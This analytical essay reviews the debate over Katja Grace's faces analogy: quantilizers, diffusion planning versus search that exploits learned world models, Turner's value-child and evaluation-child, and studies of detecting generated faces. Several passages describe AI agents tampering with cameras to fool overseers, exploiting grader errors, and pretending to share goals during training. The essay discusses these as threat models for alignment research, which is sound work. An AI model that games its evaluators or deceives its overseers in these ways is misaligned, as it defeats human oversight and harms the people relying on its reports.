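The corpse example usefully corrects the picture of a grotesque face, but it is hardly reassuring. In the weighted distribution, p suppresses only errors that are also atypical. A bad outcome that is realistic and scores highly still gets a high weight, and a realistic plan for reaching it would probably work.

Critics answered that people avoid maximizing a face score because it fails, which was the point of the example. They also argued that staying typical lowers quality. Someone who wants an excellent essay must be able to tell what makes an essay excellent, and being good at producing typical essays is not enough. Faces lose little quality this way because good faces are typical. One critic predicted that if engineers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and then used a classifier to guide it toward faces, it would be very hard or impossible to get faces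 that weren't nightmarish. The critic thought that most good futures would also look strange from the present, so a planner that stays close to what has happened before could not reach them.

A planner that learns from human behavior is also limited to plans that people would think of, and it copies their mistakes. The commenter replied that a planner can go beyond human ideas by learning from futures that its own world model generates. He or she granted that this would bias the plans more and more toward high scores and would need some correction. With such a correction the plans might stay sensible, but their safety would no longer come from resembling what humans do.

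Another objection was that a quantilizer with a human base distribution might build a maximizer, since a human might try this and it could score very well. If humans would do it once in ten thousand decisions, a 1% quantilizer might do it once in a hundred. MIRI had anticipated this in 2015. It answered that building a maximizer may be a good way to get a high score but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, so an agent under whose base distribution such delegation is bizarre would avoid it. This works only if the base distribution gives such delegation a tiny probability.

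Another commenter doubted that diffusion planning was strong enough to matter. They wrote that programs use tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves, to find very rare and very valuable plans, but that such searches optimize so hard that they exploit errors in most learned world models. The defender of diffusion planning replied that tree search would not scale as well as learned planning.

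### Sampling many plans and choosing one

Researchers have since tested both kinds of planner, mostly on simulated robots. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on fixed records of past behavior. They compared guidance with a simpler method that draws many plans without guidance and uses a learned critic to pick the best. The simpler method did best overall. It performed better in two kinds of maze but slightly worse than classifier-free guidance in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to complete several tasks. The maze records contained many near-optimal examples, while most of the kitchen examples were mediocre. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest that choosing among typical plans works better if enough of them are already good. This fits the critics' point about atypical futures, although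 the kitchen is a single case and the gap was small.

*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds weaknesses in guidance, including poor selection of samples and drift away from the training data. According to *DPDP* (2026), recent planners search over half-finished plans, rank finished ones or stitch short ones together. Many of them plan only a sequence of states, and a separate network then predicts which action leads from one state to the next. Because that network learned from recorded behavior, it tends to output the most common action rather than the best one, however carefully the planner chose the plan.

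*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of sampling and search. They used the same frozen world models (networks that predict the results of a sequence of actions) and changed only the planning method. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze.

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Draw one plan from a learned generator | 44.7% |
| Draw many plans, pick the one with the best predicted result | 78.7% |
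| Search for the best predicted result, up to 90 steps of adjustment | 67.6% |
| Draw many plans, adjust each for 5 steps while keeping it close to the original, then pick | 89.1% |

The long search used about 80 times as much computation as picking from many samples and did worse. During the search, the actual distance from the target fell in the first ten steps and then stopped improving, while the predicted distance kept falling. The world model picked the best of eight plans from the generator 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess, but it did no better than guessing when the eight plans came from long searches.

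The best method in the table lies between sampling and maximizing, since it searches briefly near plans that were already plausible. In a separate test with one of the world models, success rose from 84.0% with no adjustment to 94.7% with two adjustment steps, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. The gain is clear, but with 150 attempts at each setting, the later decline could be due to chance.

### When a longer search exploits the world model

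Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a search finds a good plan and then abandons it for a bad one. Their main planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, draws 300 new ones similar to those, and repeats. After every round they ran the current plan in the simulator. On Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door into another room, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the predicted result kept improving. By round 30 the planner was failing 52% of the problems it had solved at some point.

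They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the planner stopped solving 14% to 68% of the problems it had solved before, and in the other six it stopped solving at most 8%. Strong search therefore exploited the learned model in about half of these cases. *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in a much smaller experiment. Successes out of 16 fell from 9 to 8 to 7 as the number of updates given to one planning decision rose from 4 to 8 to 12, but all the differences came from a single scene.

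The failures that Tian and colleagues found are evidence against the claim that a planner's bad plans would be visibly unrealistic. The predicted futures of the failed plans looked entirely normal. On Wall, all but one of them ended as close to the training data as real images do, so a check on whether the predicted outcome is typical would have missed nearly all of them. Limiting each action to the range seen in training cut the losses on Wall from 52% to 37%, but did not reduce them on a task with a robot arm and a cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The failures were harmless, as the commenter had expected, but the worst possible outcome in these simulations is an agent on the wrong side of a wall or a cube in the wrong place.

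Much of the trouble on Wall arose because the recorded positions in the training data disagreed with the images, which made the model underestimate by half how far an action moves the agent. The usual test on held-out data looked normal, but the search selected plans that exploited this error. With corrected data, the losses fell from 52% to 5%, and success rose to 82%. Tian and colleagues also raised success to 76% without correcting the data, by adding a small network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalizes plans whose actions don't match.

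Too little search is often the problem instead. In an experiment in *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned world model with the simulator's true rules barely improved the planner, because it was failing to find good plans rather than misjudging them. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes the two failures by checking whether the world model rates a plan known to work above every plan the search tried. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the model rated the working plan highest in 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another, so a better search could have helped. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the working plan was never rated highest.

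The planner's goal was sound on Metaworld. Jia and colleagues found that its score separated successes from failures very well when applied to what actually happened (0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but was close to guessing, at 0.54, when applied to what the model predicted would happen. Averaging the 30 most relevant stretches of recorded demonstrations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 tasks, while letting the model choose among such stretches solved at most 87. Making the search four times as large improved real outcomes only where the search had been missing good plans.

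Jia and colleagues classed Wall with the tasks that need more search, but Tian and colleagues found that more search made results on Wall worse. Both can be true, because a model may score a known solution higher than any plan the search has found, and the search may also have replaced a good plan with a worse one that has a better predicted outcome.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a remedy close to the one the commenter suggested in 2022. The simulator runs the planner's plans, and the world model trains on the results. This corrects the model where the search tends to go. The method requires a simulator that gives the right answer, which engineers have for a maze but not for what people value.

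## Arguments over how a powerful agent would use a learned value

Engineers decide whether a maze robot samples its plans or searches for them. The 2022 argument, however, was about agents far more capable than people, and nobody had one to examine, so both sides reasoned from what people would want such an agent for and from how creatures with values seem to think.

### A typical essay and an excellent one

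One commenter on the LessWrong thread argued for maximizing using the example of an essay. Someone who wants to write a really good essay doesn't care which essay is most probable. A language model assigns a probability to every text, and the commenter pointed out that its most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length. Typical essays are better than that, but the writer wants one that is better than typical. To get it, the writer needs a sense of what makes an essay good that is reliable enough to choose by.

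The commenter thought the same was true of values. People would train a function to score states of the world in order to choose among them, so its scores would have to stay reliable when an agent searched hard for the highest-scoring state. The counterpart of a face generator would be a program that samples typical states of the world. It would produce wars and epidemics about as often as they have occurred in history, which is not what people want from a superintelligence.

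In his recorded conversation with Fernandez, Erdil described a talk he had seen about designing proteins. The naive method is to train a classifier to predict a useful property from a protein's structure, then adjust the structure to maximize the prediction. He said this gives garbage because the search leaves the range of proteins the classifier learned from. Staying inside that range doesn't work either, because the goal is to find a protein that doesn't exist yet.

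Jenner and Treutlein pointed out that a network can produce convincing faces because its training data contain many of them, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance to train on. The obvious way to go beyond the examples is to optimize against a discriminator, and they assumed the result would not be a face. They did not see how else the analogy could extend to superhuman performance.

An agent can outdo people with little maximizing. The best of a hundred typical drafts is usually much better than a typical draft, and in the one-in-a-million example, selection that mild was almost free of risk. Another commenter on Grace's essay observed that a clever human mind running a thousand times faster, and never bored or tired, would be alarming even with no more insight. An AI could get this advantage just by sampling human-like thoughts quickly. A defender of Grace added that a network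 trained only to recognize good essays probably doesn't know enough to write one, because it learns the category's boundary rather than what good essays contain. This is a fair objection to pure search, but a system that can both write and recognize good essays still has to choose between drafts.

It is also unclear why anyone would build an agent that selects extremely hard. Grace lists the usual reasons for expecting AI systems to pursue goals: goal-directed behavior is worth money, training may produce it unintentionally, and "coherence arguments" suggest that a system with some goals may come to pursue them more strongly over time. She thinks a system could be commercially competitive while only making an outcome more likely by familiar means. Jenner and Treutlein accept this for a task like driving a car. But a goal that humanity cannot yet achieve, such as preventing every disease,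 requires a method nobody has found, and they expect most such methods to include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes goals harder. An AI might win an election just by placing advertisements well, but that might not be enough if the other party has an AI too.

This is a good reason to expect pressure toward wider search, but it doesn't show that the search will reach the highest-scoring plan. Jenner and Treutlein also believe that some goals, such as stopping anyone else from building a destructive AI, are hard enough to require dangerous plans, though they admit that this belief rests on fuzzy intuitions.

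### When looking good and being good come apart

Jenner and Treutlein grant that a score whose errors are always small would do little harm. But they expect the score to be close to perfect in situations that people can easily understand and completely wrong in some others. Their example comes from research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows when its overseers can't check for themselves.

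Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and people rate its work by watching camera footage. They rate it highly when the diamond is on its stand and poorly when the stand is empty. These ratings fit both a function that tracks whether the diamond is there and one that tracks whether the footage shows a diamond. The two functions agree until something tampers with the camera, after which the second can return a high rating even when the diamond is gone. An agent that searches for high ratings might well find a way to tamper with the camera, since fooling it can be easier than stopping a thief.

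More ratings of the same kind would not separate the two functions, because tampered footage would fool the raters too. Jenner and Treutlein therefore don't regard limited training data, which Grace emphasizes, as the main problem. They think even a perfect prediction of what people would say about any pair of outcomes would be unsafe to maximize. A commenter worried more about having too few examples of human preferences. One of the two authors replied that this failure is at least easy to see, so developers can hold a system back until they fix it, but conceded that they had perhaps dismissed the worry too quickly.

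A picture that looks like a face to people is, for practical purposes, a picture of a face, but a plan can look excellent and still be terrible. Fernandez and Erdil agreed that this was an important weakness in the analogy.

Fernandez tried to repair the analogy. Engineers could train a network to score descriptions of possible worlds, giving a high score only if people are confident that a world is good, and a low score if they think it is bad, are unsure, or disagree. He said he would feel pretty happy if a network learned this function as well as networks have learned faces. Erdil first objected that a small change in a description can have enormous consequences. For instance, a world like this one but with a different geometry of space and time would have different chemistry. Fernandez answered that people would be unsure about such a world, so it would score low. Erdil then pointed out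 that an AI could propose worlds that people would be sure about but wrong. It might learn to predict the judge rather than the world, which could even be the simpler task. Fernandez accepted this. His repair handles mistakes people know they might make, but in the diamond example people don't suspect they are mistaken.

Fernandez had thought the pages on values were the best part of Grace's essay, but the conversation changed his mind about what the faces establish. By the end he was saying that she had moved the problem from the complexity of human values to eliciting latent knowledge. Erdil thought that fragility still mattered, because a hidden mistake does so much harm only if a powerful optimizer turns it into a disaster. He was less worried about AI than Grace was, but not because of her arguments.

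They also differed over how bad the failures would be. Fernandez said he would feel much better about an AI whose actions were almost all good than about one whose every action served some awful end. Erdil replied that many AIs would be making many decisions, so even rare errors would eventually happen. But Erdil expected most failures to distort what civilization values, and only a few to leave a future worth nothing.

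### Two children at school

Turner thought Soares's reply was confused about how agents use their values. He said he was not looking for the romantic relationship that would most strongly activate his concept of an awesome relationship. If he thought of a plan that would do so, he would be very inclined to follow it, but no part of him was searching for that plan, and he did not want to find it.

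Turner developed this in three essays in late 2022. The first imagines a mother whose child has been goofing off at school. In one version, she makes the child care about working hard and behaving well. Turner calls this child value-child. In the other, she makes the child care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behavior. He calls this one evaluation-child. Both children start to study.

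Evaluation-child chooses plans by imagining how his mother would rate them. As he gets smarter, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve being near the gym, so he works a little less and spends a little more time there. Much later, he understands his model of her well enough to find a pattern of blackboard scribbles that, viewed from the right angle, gets a rating of ten million, when good plans used to get eight or nine. Value-child, who cares about working hard, could become just as intelligent but would have no reason to look for the scribbles, because making them isn't hard work.

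In Turner's example, evaluation-child consults a prediction of his mother's ratings and does not tamper with her brain. The same thing would happen if he consulted a prediction of Albert Einstein's ratings. Turner's claim concerns what the trained agent is trying to achieve, so he is not objecting to the use of ratings in training. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent agent trying to get high grades from it, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He therefore agrees with Soares that the outcome that maximizes a learned score would be terrible, but he denies that an agent with values has to pursue it.

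He also noticed that simple goals don't help evaluation-child. A superintelligent agent that maximizes somebody's assessment of whether it has petted a dog, or played tic-tac-toe well, will also find ways to exploit errors in the assessment. If that is right, the complexity of human values doesn't cause the problem, and a network's ability to learn complicated things, which the faces demonstrate, doesn't solve it.

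In the third essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner defines a value as an influence on decisions that operates in some range of situations. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits, such as reaching for candy in plain sight or planning a trip to get some when hungry. Someone who lost several of these habits, or in whom some grew stronger, would still value candy. The person's brain need not contain a number that measures candy-value, so Turner thinks it is a mistake to talk about maximizing it. Someone who found the relevant brain cells and searched for whatever made them fire fastest would probably find a situation that triggers them falsely and might contain no candy.

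An agent that can think about its own thinking has a further protection against inputs that would fool it, because its values guide what it considers next as well as what it does. In Turner's example, an AI that values diamonds is wondering how to get more of them. It could look for plans that involve simulating a manipulative superintelligence, which might talk it into something worthless, or it could look for improvements to its method of making diamonds. The AI predicts that the first line of thought would lead to fewer diamonds, so it takes the second.

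Value-child does this on a small scale in Turner's second essay. He arrives at school, finds his friends talking about a video game, and predicts that he will daydream in math class if he stays, so he makes an excuse and leaves. Turner also mentions a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he can stay away from the house, and his values can be good enough without being good in every possible situation.

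One reader suggested that value-child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner granted that value-child could make such a mistake, but said he would not be looking for one. In best-of-N terms, someone who compares three research projects for next month may overrate one of them, but has not searched a million projects for the one that is easiest to overrate.

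### Wrong values without a grader

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the most sustained reply, in the comments. He observed that nearly every promising proposal uses information from people about what is good to influence which plans an AI carries out, and that this process can go wrong whether or not the AI cares about ratings. Turner had compared a badly motivated evaluation-child with a value-child whose values came out right. Shah asked why training would not instead produce an almost-value-child, who values challenges that require hard work and so enrolls in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse.

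Turner answered that an agent does not need perfect values. He argued that a diamond-making AI that lost its habit of adjusting plans to include more diamonds would adjust its plans less often, but this would not lead to a universe without diamonds. He had also imagined two people fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. He thought superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds, whereas an AI that cares about evaluations of diamonds would not.

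Shah replied that these were the wrong imperfections to consider. Turner's recipe for a diamond-making AI is to reward a trained model when it collects diamonds. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the plan that produced it, the AI may develop a tendency to favor plans that produce pictures. Or the AI might be rewarded for thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, which lead to diamonds for a while, and much later fill the universe with clear quartz. In Turner's account, values do the optimizing, so a wrong value would optimize hard for the wrong thing.

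Shah seems to me to have the stronger argument. Turner's examples change a value's strength or slightly change its object, while Shah's give the value a different object. Turner's resemble the small, spread-out errors that Grace expects, and Shah's resemble the hacked camera, except that the trainer is now the one fooled. This is still an improvement in one respect, because rewards only have to be right during training, when the agent may still be fairly weak, whereas a grader that the agent tries to maximize has to withstand everything the agent ever thinks of. Shah doubted that this advantage was large. A well-motivated agent could ruin its values as it became smarter, just as some people would harm themselves if they could edit their own brains. A good grader could also inspect all the reasoning behind a plan and reject any plan that made the agent smarter without improving the grader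 to match.

They also disagreed about whether an agent with its own values avoids exploiting flaws in them. Shah imagined an AI with many diamond factories that discovers it can save energy by letting in some impurities. At that scale a saving of 0.001% is huge, so the AI has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its search for efficiency therefore pushes it toward borderline cases of its own concept. Turner replied that this AI wants to avoid errors, whereas an AI that maximizes grades seeks them out. Shah asked what standard defined an error. If an AI wants high grades and gets them with scribbles, he argued, that is an error only to people who wanted something else. Such an AI might also take care that nothing spoiled its grades.

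A later commenter separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, that agents do what their own evaluations favor, is close to a truism. The second, that agents think about how to make their own evaluations come out high, is true of hedonists but not of people in general. Turner said he did not object to this. He had never denied the first claim, and his warnings were about the second.

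But even the first claim involves some selection by an imperfect evaluation, and the danger grows as the search widens. Another commenter remarked that searching more widely for plans in their own life made them more likely to find an unusually good idea, but also one that would fool them into doing something really bad. Turner has shown that having values doesn't commit an agent to searching for whatever maximizes them, and that a reflective agent has a reason to avoid that search. But avoiding it protects whatever values the agent has, so an AI that values pictures of diamonds has no reason to be wary of a plan that yields only pictures.

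### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Yudkowsky, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, argues that an AI might know human values without acting on them. If an agent has a false belief, its predictions fail, which gives it a reason to correct the belief. Nothing similar prompts it to correct a goal that matches what people want in training situations but differs elsewhere. It can pursue such a goal with complete consistency and great success. An AI's knowledge of human values should therefore improve as it becomes more capable, while its goals could stay as training left them.

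Jenner and Treutlein apply this to the hacked sensors. The AI in their example might know that its overseers would be horrified, but this would help only if somebody had found a way to make it pursue its best understanding of what people want. Otherwise it will pursue whatever stand-in it learned. Grace set aside the possibility that an AI only pretends to share human goals during training, so her argument depends on someone else ruling it out.

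Her point about description still holds. Anyone who wants to aim an AI at human values first needs an accurate concept of them to exist. Generated faces are evidence that a network can learn a very detailed concept from examples, but not that anyone can aim an AI at one.

A generator doesn't face the problem of aiming in the same form, because training shapes its outputs directly. It has no separate step at which it could use its knowledge of faces to draw something else. An AI that simply produced what a decent person would do might be similar, at least in situations like those in its training data. The gap between knowing human values and caring about them appears when a system uses its knowledge to pursue a goal, which critics of the analogy expect powerful systems to do.

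One commenter proposed avoiding a learned model of human values. Agents with very different goals tend to want the same things along the way, such as resources and freedom of action, so an altruistic AI could maximize people's ability to do whatever they turn out to want. The commenter called this ability empowerment and argued that it is the best stand-in for unknown values precisely when optimization is strong. Another participant doubted that the concept would hold up under heavy optimization. One reason for doubt is that the AI would still need some measure of how empowered people are, and that measure could be wrong in the same ways as a measure of diamonds or faces.

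### Two people's values, each maximized

The claim that every small error in values is fatal under extreme optimization may be too strong, because people's values also differ from one another. In the January 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asked whether the argument implies that most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other. The word comes from a thought experiment about an AI that converts everything into paperclips, and here it means any agent whose ideal future would be worthless to someone else.

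People who think alike might still create very different futures if they had enough power. Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future include endless repetition of one perfect experience and lives spent inside a convincing illusion, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with either. Classical and negative utilitarians have similar backgrounds and habits of thought. But if they could arrange a universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss because they want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty because they want as little suffering as possible. Even two people who want only pleasure might disagree slightly about which state of mind is the most pleasant.

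By the same reasoning, strictly speaking, nobody could trust even their own future self with the universe, because reading a book or falling in love slightly changes what a person values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold it. He presents it as what the premises imply unless something else blocks the inference.

Erdil and Fernandez ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure a difference in values. Fernandez suggested measuring the distance between his values and someone else's as the difference in how good the universe would be, by his own standards, if it were arranged according to each. Erdil expected this distance to be very large even for the two of them. Fernandez agreed, but guessed that it was smaller than the distance between himself and a random person.

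Grace considers an AI acceptable if it is no worse than some other human, which is little comfort if another person's ideal future would be nearly worthless. But if that future would be quite good, then extreme optimization for different values can still produce a good outcome, and anyone who expects an AI's errors to be fatal has to explain why they are worse than the differences between people's values.

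The answer depends partly on how the things people value combine. Suppose one unit of resources is split between joy and satisfaction, in amounts j and s. Ann weights joy at 0.6 and satisfaction at 0.4, and Ben has the opposite weights. If the two goods add, Ann's value is 0.6j + 0.4s. She would put everything into joy and Ben everything into satisfaction, so Ben's ideal future is worth two-thirds as much to Ann as her own. If the goods multiply, so that each needs some of the other, Ann's value is j^0.6 × s^0.4. She would then choose a 60–40 split and Ben a 40–60 split, and his ideal is worth 92% as much to her as her own.

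| Difference between Ann and Ben | Worth of Ben's ideal future to Ann, compared with her own |
|---|---|
| Opposite weights, goods add up | 67% |
| Opposite weights, goods multiply | 92% |
| Ben gives joy no weight, goods multiply | 0% |
| Each values only one exact kind of joy, and the kinds differ slightly | 0% |

The first two rows show the kind of error Grace has in mind, and they support her view. The third is Yudkowsky's case of a missing component. The fourth is the difficult case, because a tiny difference in the description of a good eliminates all the value. Yudkowsky has said that value would fall rapidly as one altered an exact specification of worthwhile happiness. If he is right, the fourth row also describes many real disagreements between people.

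People might come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Jenner and Treutlein instead think that most human disagreements are of the mild kind and that everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them. This explains why hacked sensors are worse than an ordinary difference of opinion, but it doesn't help with the choice between a universe of bliss and an empty one.

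Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that very many people would do far better with the future than a paperclip maximizer. Later in 2024, he wrote that when he tried to imagine the futures that various other people would consider ideal after reflection, he would not be surprised to find them pretty great. He gave some reasons why the argument might fail. An agent that cares even a little about what others want can leave them a share, and a value that needs few resources, such as wanting at least one paperclip to exist, leaves room for almost anything else. He also said that the whole question needs more rigorous work.

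He also thought that paperclips make the argument look stronger than it is, since they are nothing like human values. A more realistic failure might be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. It is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before it acted radically differently from one with the right ideas. Carlsmith suggests that if two people's values can differ without ruining the future for either, the reason may also show which errors in an AI's values are tolerable.

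## Experiments on sampled faces: how accurate they are

Grace's analogy depends on the claim that networks have learned what human faces look like without leaving out anything important. She supported this claim with eight pictures and her impression of a website. Psychologists have since shown generated faces to thousands of people. In many of their experiments, the generated faces pass for photographs, but they also differ from real faces in consistent ways that viewers overlook or misread.

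### How StyleGAN learned faces

This Person Does Not Exist uses StyleGAN, a GAN that Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila developed at the chip company NVIDIA, whereas much of the 2022 argument was about diffusion models. The website Which Face Is Real? shows visitors a photograph next to a StyleGAN picture and asks them to pick the real person. According to its *Methodology*, StyleGAN's training took a few weeks and used two collections of real faces, one with thousands of pictures of celebrities and the other, called FFHQ, with 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. NVIDIA released the trained network in February 2019, so anyone could make faces without repeating the training.

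A GAN's generator learns by raising the discriminator's score, so Grace's sampler was itself made by pushing a learned score upward. But the discriminator keeps learning too, which corrects the score throughout training.

### Generated faces that pass for photographs

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 White American adults 100 White faces each, one at a time and without a time limit. Half were photographs from FFHQ, and half were generated by StyleGAN2, the next version of the network. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the photographs. Their overall accuracy was about 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Four of the five faces most often judged human were generated, and four of the five most often judged generated were photographs. Participants who mistook more generated faces for human also tended to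 be more confident.

Miller and colleagues call this effect hyperrealism, and it did not extend to every group. They reanalyzed the answers of 315 people from a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, and again found that people judged White generated faces to be human more often (69.5%) than White photographs (52.2%). For other faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, about what guessing would produce. Miller and colleagues suspect that StyleGAN2 generates more convincing White faces because about 69% of its training photographs showed White people. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a network on equal numbers of photographs from each group.

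Other researchers have since found hyperrealism too. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) showed 20 volunteers 1,440 images for about a third of a second each. The volunteers judged the best faces from a newer GAN to be real more often than they did photographs. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports the same for 126 adults aged 18 to 89, with a stronger effect among the older ones. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, untrained people with typical abilities identified only 31% of StyleGAN3 faces as fake. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces, identified 41%.

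Results vary much more for current image generators. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants recognized only 20% of ChatGPT's invented faces as synthetic. But in Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people took an online test between August 2025 and January 2026 and sorted 85.2% of portraits correctly. On phones, they caught about 80% of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 88% of those from Google's Imagen 3. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 172 young adults 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each, some of them photographs and some generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants were right 65.5% of the time, and they judged photographs to be real more often than they did generated faces, so there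 was no hyperrealism.

| Source of the generated faces | Generated faces recognized | Photographs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, White faces | 34% | 51% |
| StyleGAN2, other faces | 50% | 51% |
| ChatGPT, invented faces | 20% | 62% |
| Adobe Firefly | 57% | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4o, viewed on phones | 80% | about 85% |
| Imagen 3, viewed on phones | 88% | about 85% |

The two ChatGPT rows show that detection depends on more than the generator. Kim and Kim had each system describe a real photograph and then draw a portrait from its own description, and viewers who noticed odd texture or a painted look did better. The participants had also volunteered through social media for what was presented as a game, and they practiced on four examples with feedback. They may have been unusually interested in AI images. Kim and Kim warn against reading the high score as evidence that people in general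 are getting better at detection.

Two other studies suggest that people are close to guessing. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) classified 54% of portraits correctly, and they needed more than ten seconds per picture to do meaningfully better than chance. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identify about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.

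### What the viewers missed

If a generator had copied the distribution of photographs exactly, viewers could do better or worse than chance at telling its faces from real ones only by luck. Hyperrealism is therefore evidence that StyleGAN2 did not copy the distribution exactly. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, reversing every answer would have made 57% of them correct.

A simple computer program classified the same faces far more accurately than people did. Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people, who did not know that any of the faces were generated, to rate them for one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry, smoothness of skin or how familiar the face seemed. The program learned to tell generated faces from photographs using only the average ratings, and it classified 93 of the 100 generated faces and 95 of the 100 photographs correctly. People could see the differences but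 misinterpreted them. Generated faces seemed better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable, and participants took all three as signs of a real person.

The program's accuracy gives a lower limit on how much the two sets of faces differ. When half the faces are generated, the best possible detector is right with probability

1/2 + D/2,

where D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one group of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An accuracy of 94% means that D is at least 0.88, give or take the error from testing on only 200 faces. Human guessing at 50% would set no limit at all, because it is compatible with any value of D.

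But a large D need not mean that the faces are bad. If a generator left the same faint pattern of pixels in the corner of every picture, a detector could reach 100% accuracy even though every picture might show a perfect face. Many automatic detectors rely on such traces. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* lists telltale artifacts, differences in symmetry, and unusual frequency patterns (how an image divides into fine and coarse detail). Detectors can also be narrow, like a popular browser extension that Miller and colleagues say works only on StyleGAN faces. The introduction to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* says that current automatic tools are not accurate enough.

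The difference researchers discuss most is that generated faces are too average. In *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, Ivory and Nightingale (2026) located 478 points on each of 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 Firefly faces, then calculated how far each face was from the average real face of the same gender and race. The StyleGAN2 faces were about 13% closer to the average than the photographs were, and the Firefly faces about 11% closer. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the averages were made from the same photographs, which makes the photographs seem slightly closer to average than they are.

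It is less clear that averageness fools people. Natalie Ebner, who led the Florida study, thinks generated faces look real because they resemble a prototype, which makes them easier for the brain to process. Yet Ivory and Nightingale found that viewers were no worse at classifying the more average faces, whatever the faces' source, gender or race. Viewers in the Firefly experiment rated the photographs as slightly less distinctive than the generated faces. People's sense of an average face may differ from the geometric average, or they may be responding to something else, such as smooth skin. In the same experiment, viewers who said they relied more on skin smoothness were more accurate.

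People can learn to use these differences. In *Too good to be true*, 36 super-recognizers outperformed a typical group by 15%, apparently because they noticed that the generated faces were too average. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (UNSW, 2026) likewise reports that the most advanced faces look suspicious because too much about them is right. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that training people to look for the right cues nearly doubled their accuracy. Some participants in the training study, at the Australian National University, reached nearly perfect accuracy, according to *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026).

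Whether sampled faces are "indistinguishable" from real ones thus depends on who is looking and when. Fernandez's remark that people judge pictures of faces almost flawlessly is plausible if it means judging whether a picture looks like a face, but wrong if it means judging whether the person exists. Grace's argument needs only the first kind of judgment, and slightly smoother skin or more regular features are the sort of small, widely spread error she had in mind. An agent that needed to know whether a person was real would have a different problem, because a picture that most people accept as real might well be fake.

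### Broken faces and missing faces

None of these experiments measures how often a generator fails badly. Miller and colleagues removed pictures with obvious flaws, such as an extra face in the background, before showing the rest to anyone, and Ivory and Nightingale used sets that researchers had screened in the same way. Screening makes sense for studying deception, since a fraudster would also discard a broken face. But it means that no measurement here supports Grace's impression that misshapen faces are very rare, or Erdil's guess of one or two in a million. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one face in a million is broken, somebody would have to look at about three million faces and find none broken.

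Viewers catch obvious failures. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of generated images and 74% of photographs, but accuracy on individual generated images ranged from 32% to 99%. The easiest to identify had unmistakable flaws and included a portrait, a posed group and a full-length picture of a person, so a generator that does well on a centered face may still have trouble with the rest of the body.

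The failure rate also depends on truncation, a setting in many face generators that pulls the numbers behind each picture partway toward their average. This produces fewer broken faces but less variety. Nierula and colleagues used it to reduce flaws, and Ivory and Nightingale list it as one reason GAN faces tend to be less diverse than photographs. A low failure rate may therefore be partly due to the generator avoiding unusual faces.

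Tests that show one face at a time cannot reveal whether a generator leaves out some kinds of people. If it never drew anyone over eighty, each face might still look flawless to a viewer judging them one by one. A single picture can reveal a missing nose, which is Grace's example, but not a missing kind of person. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Grace's purpose, since Yudkowsky's worry was about missing components.

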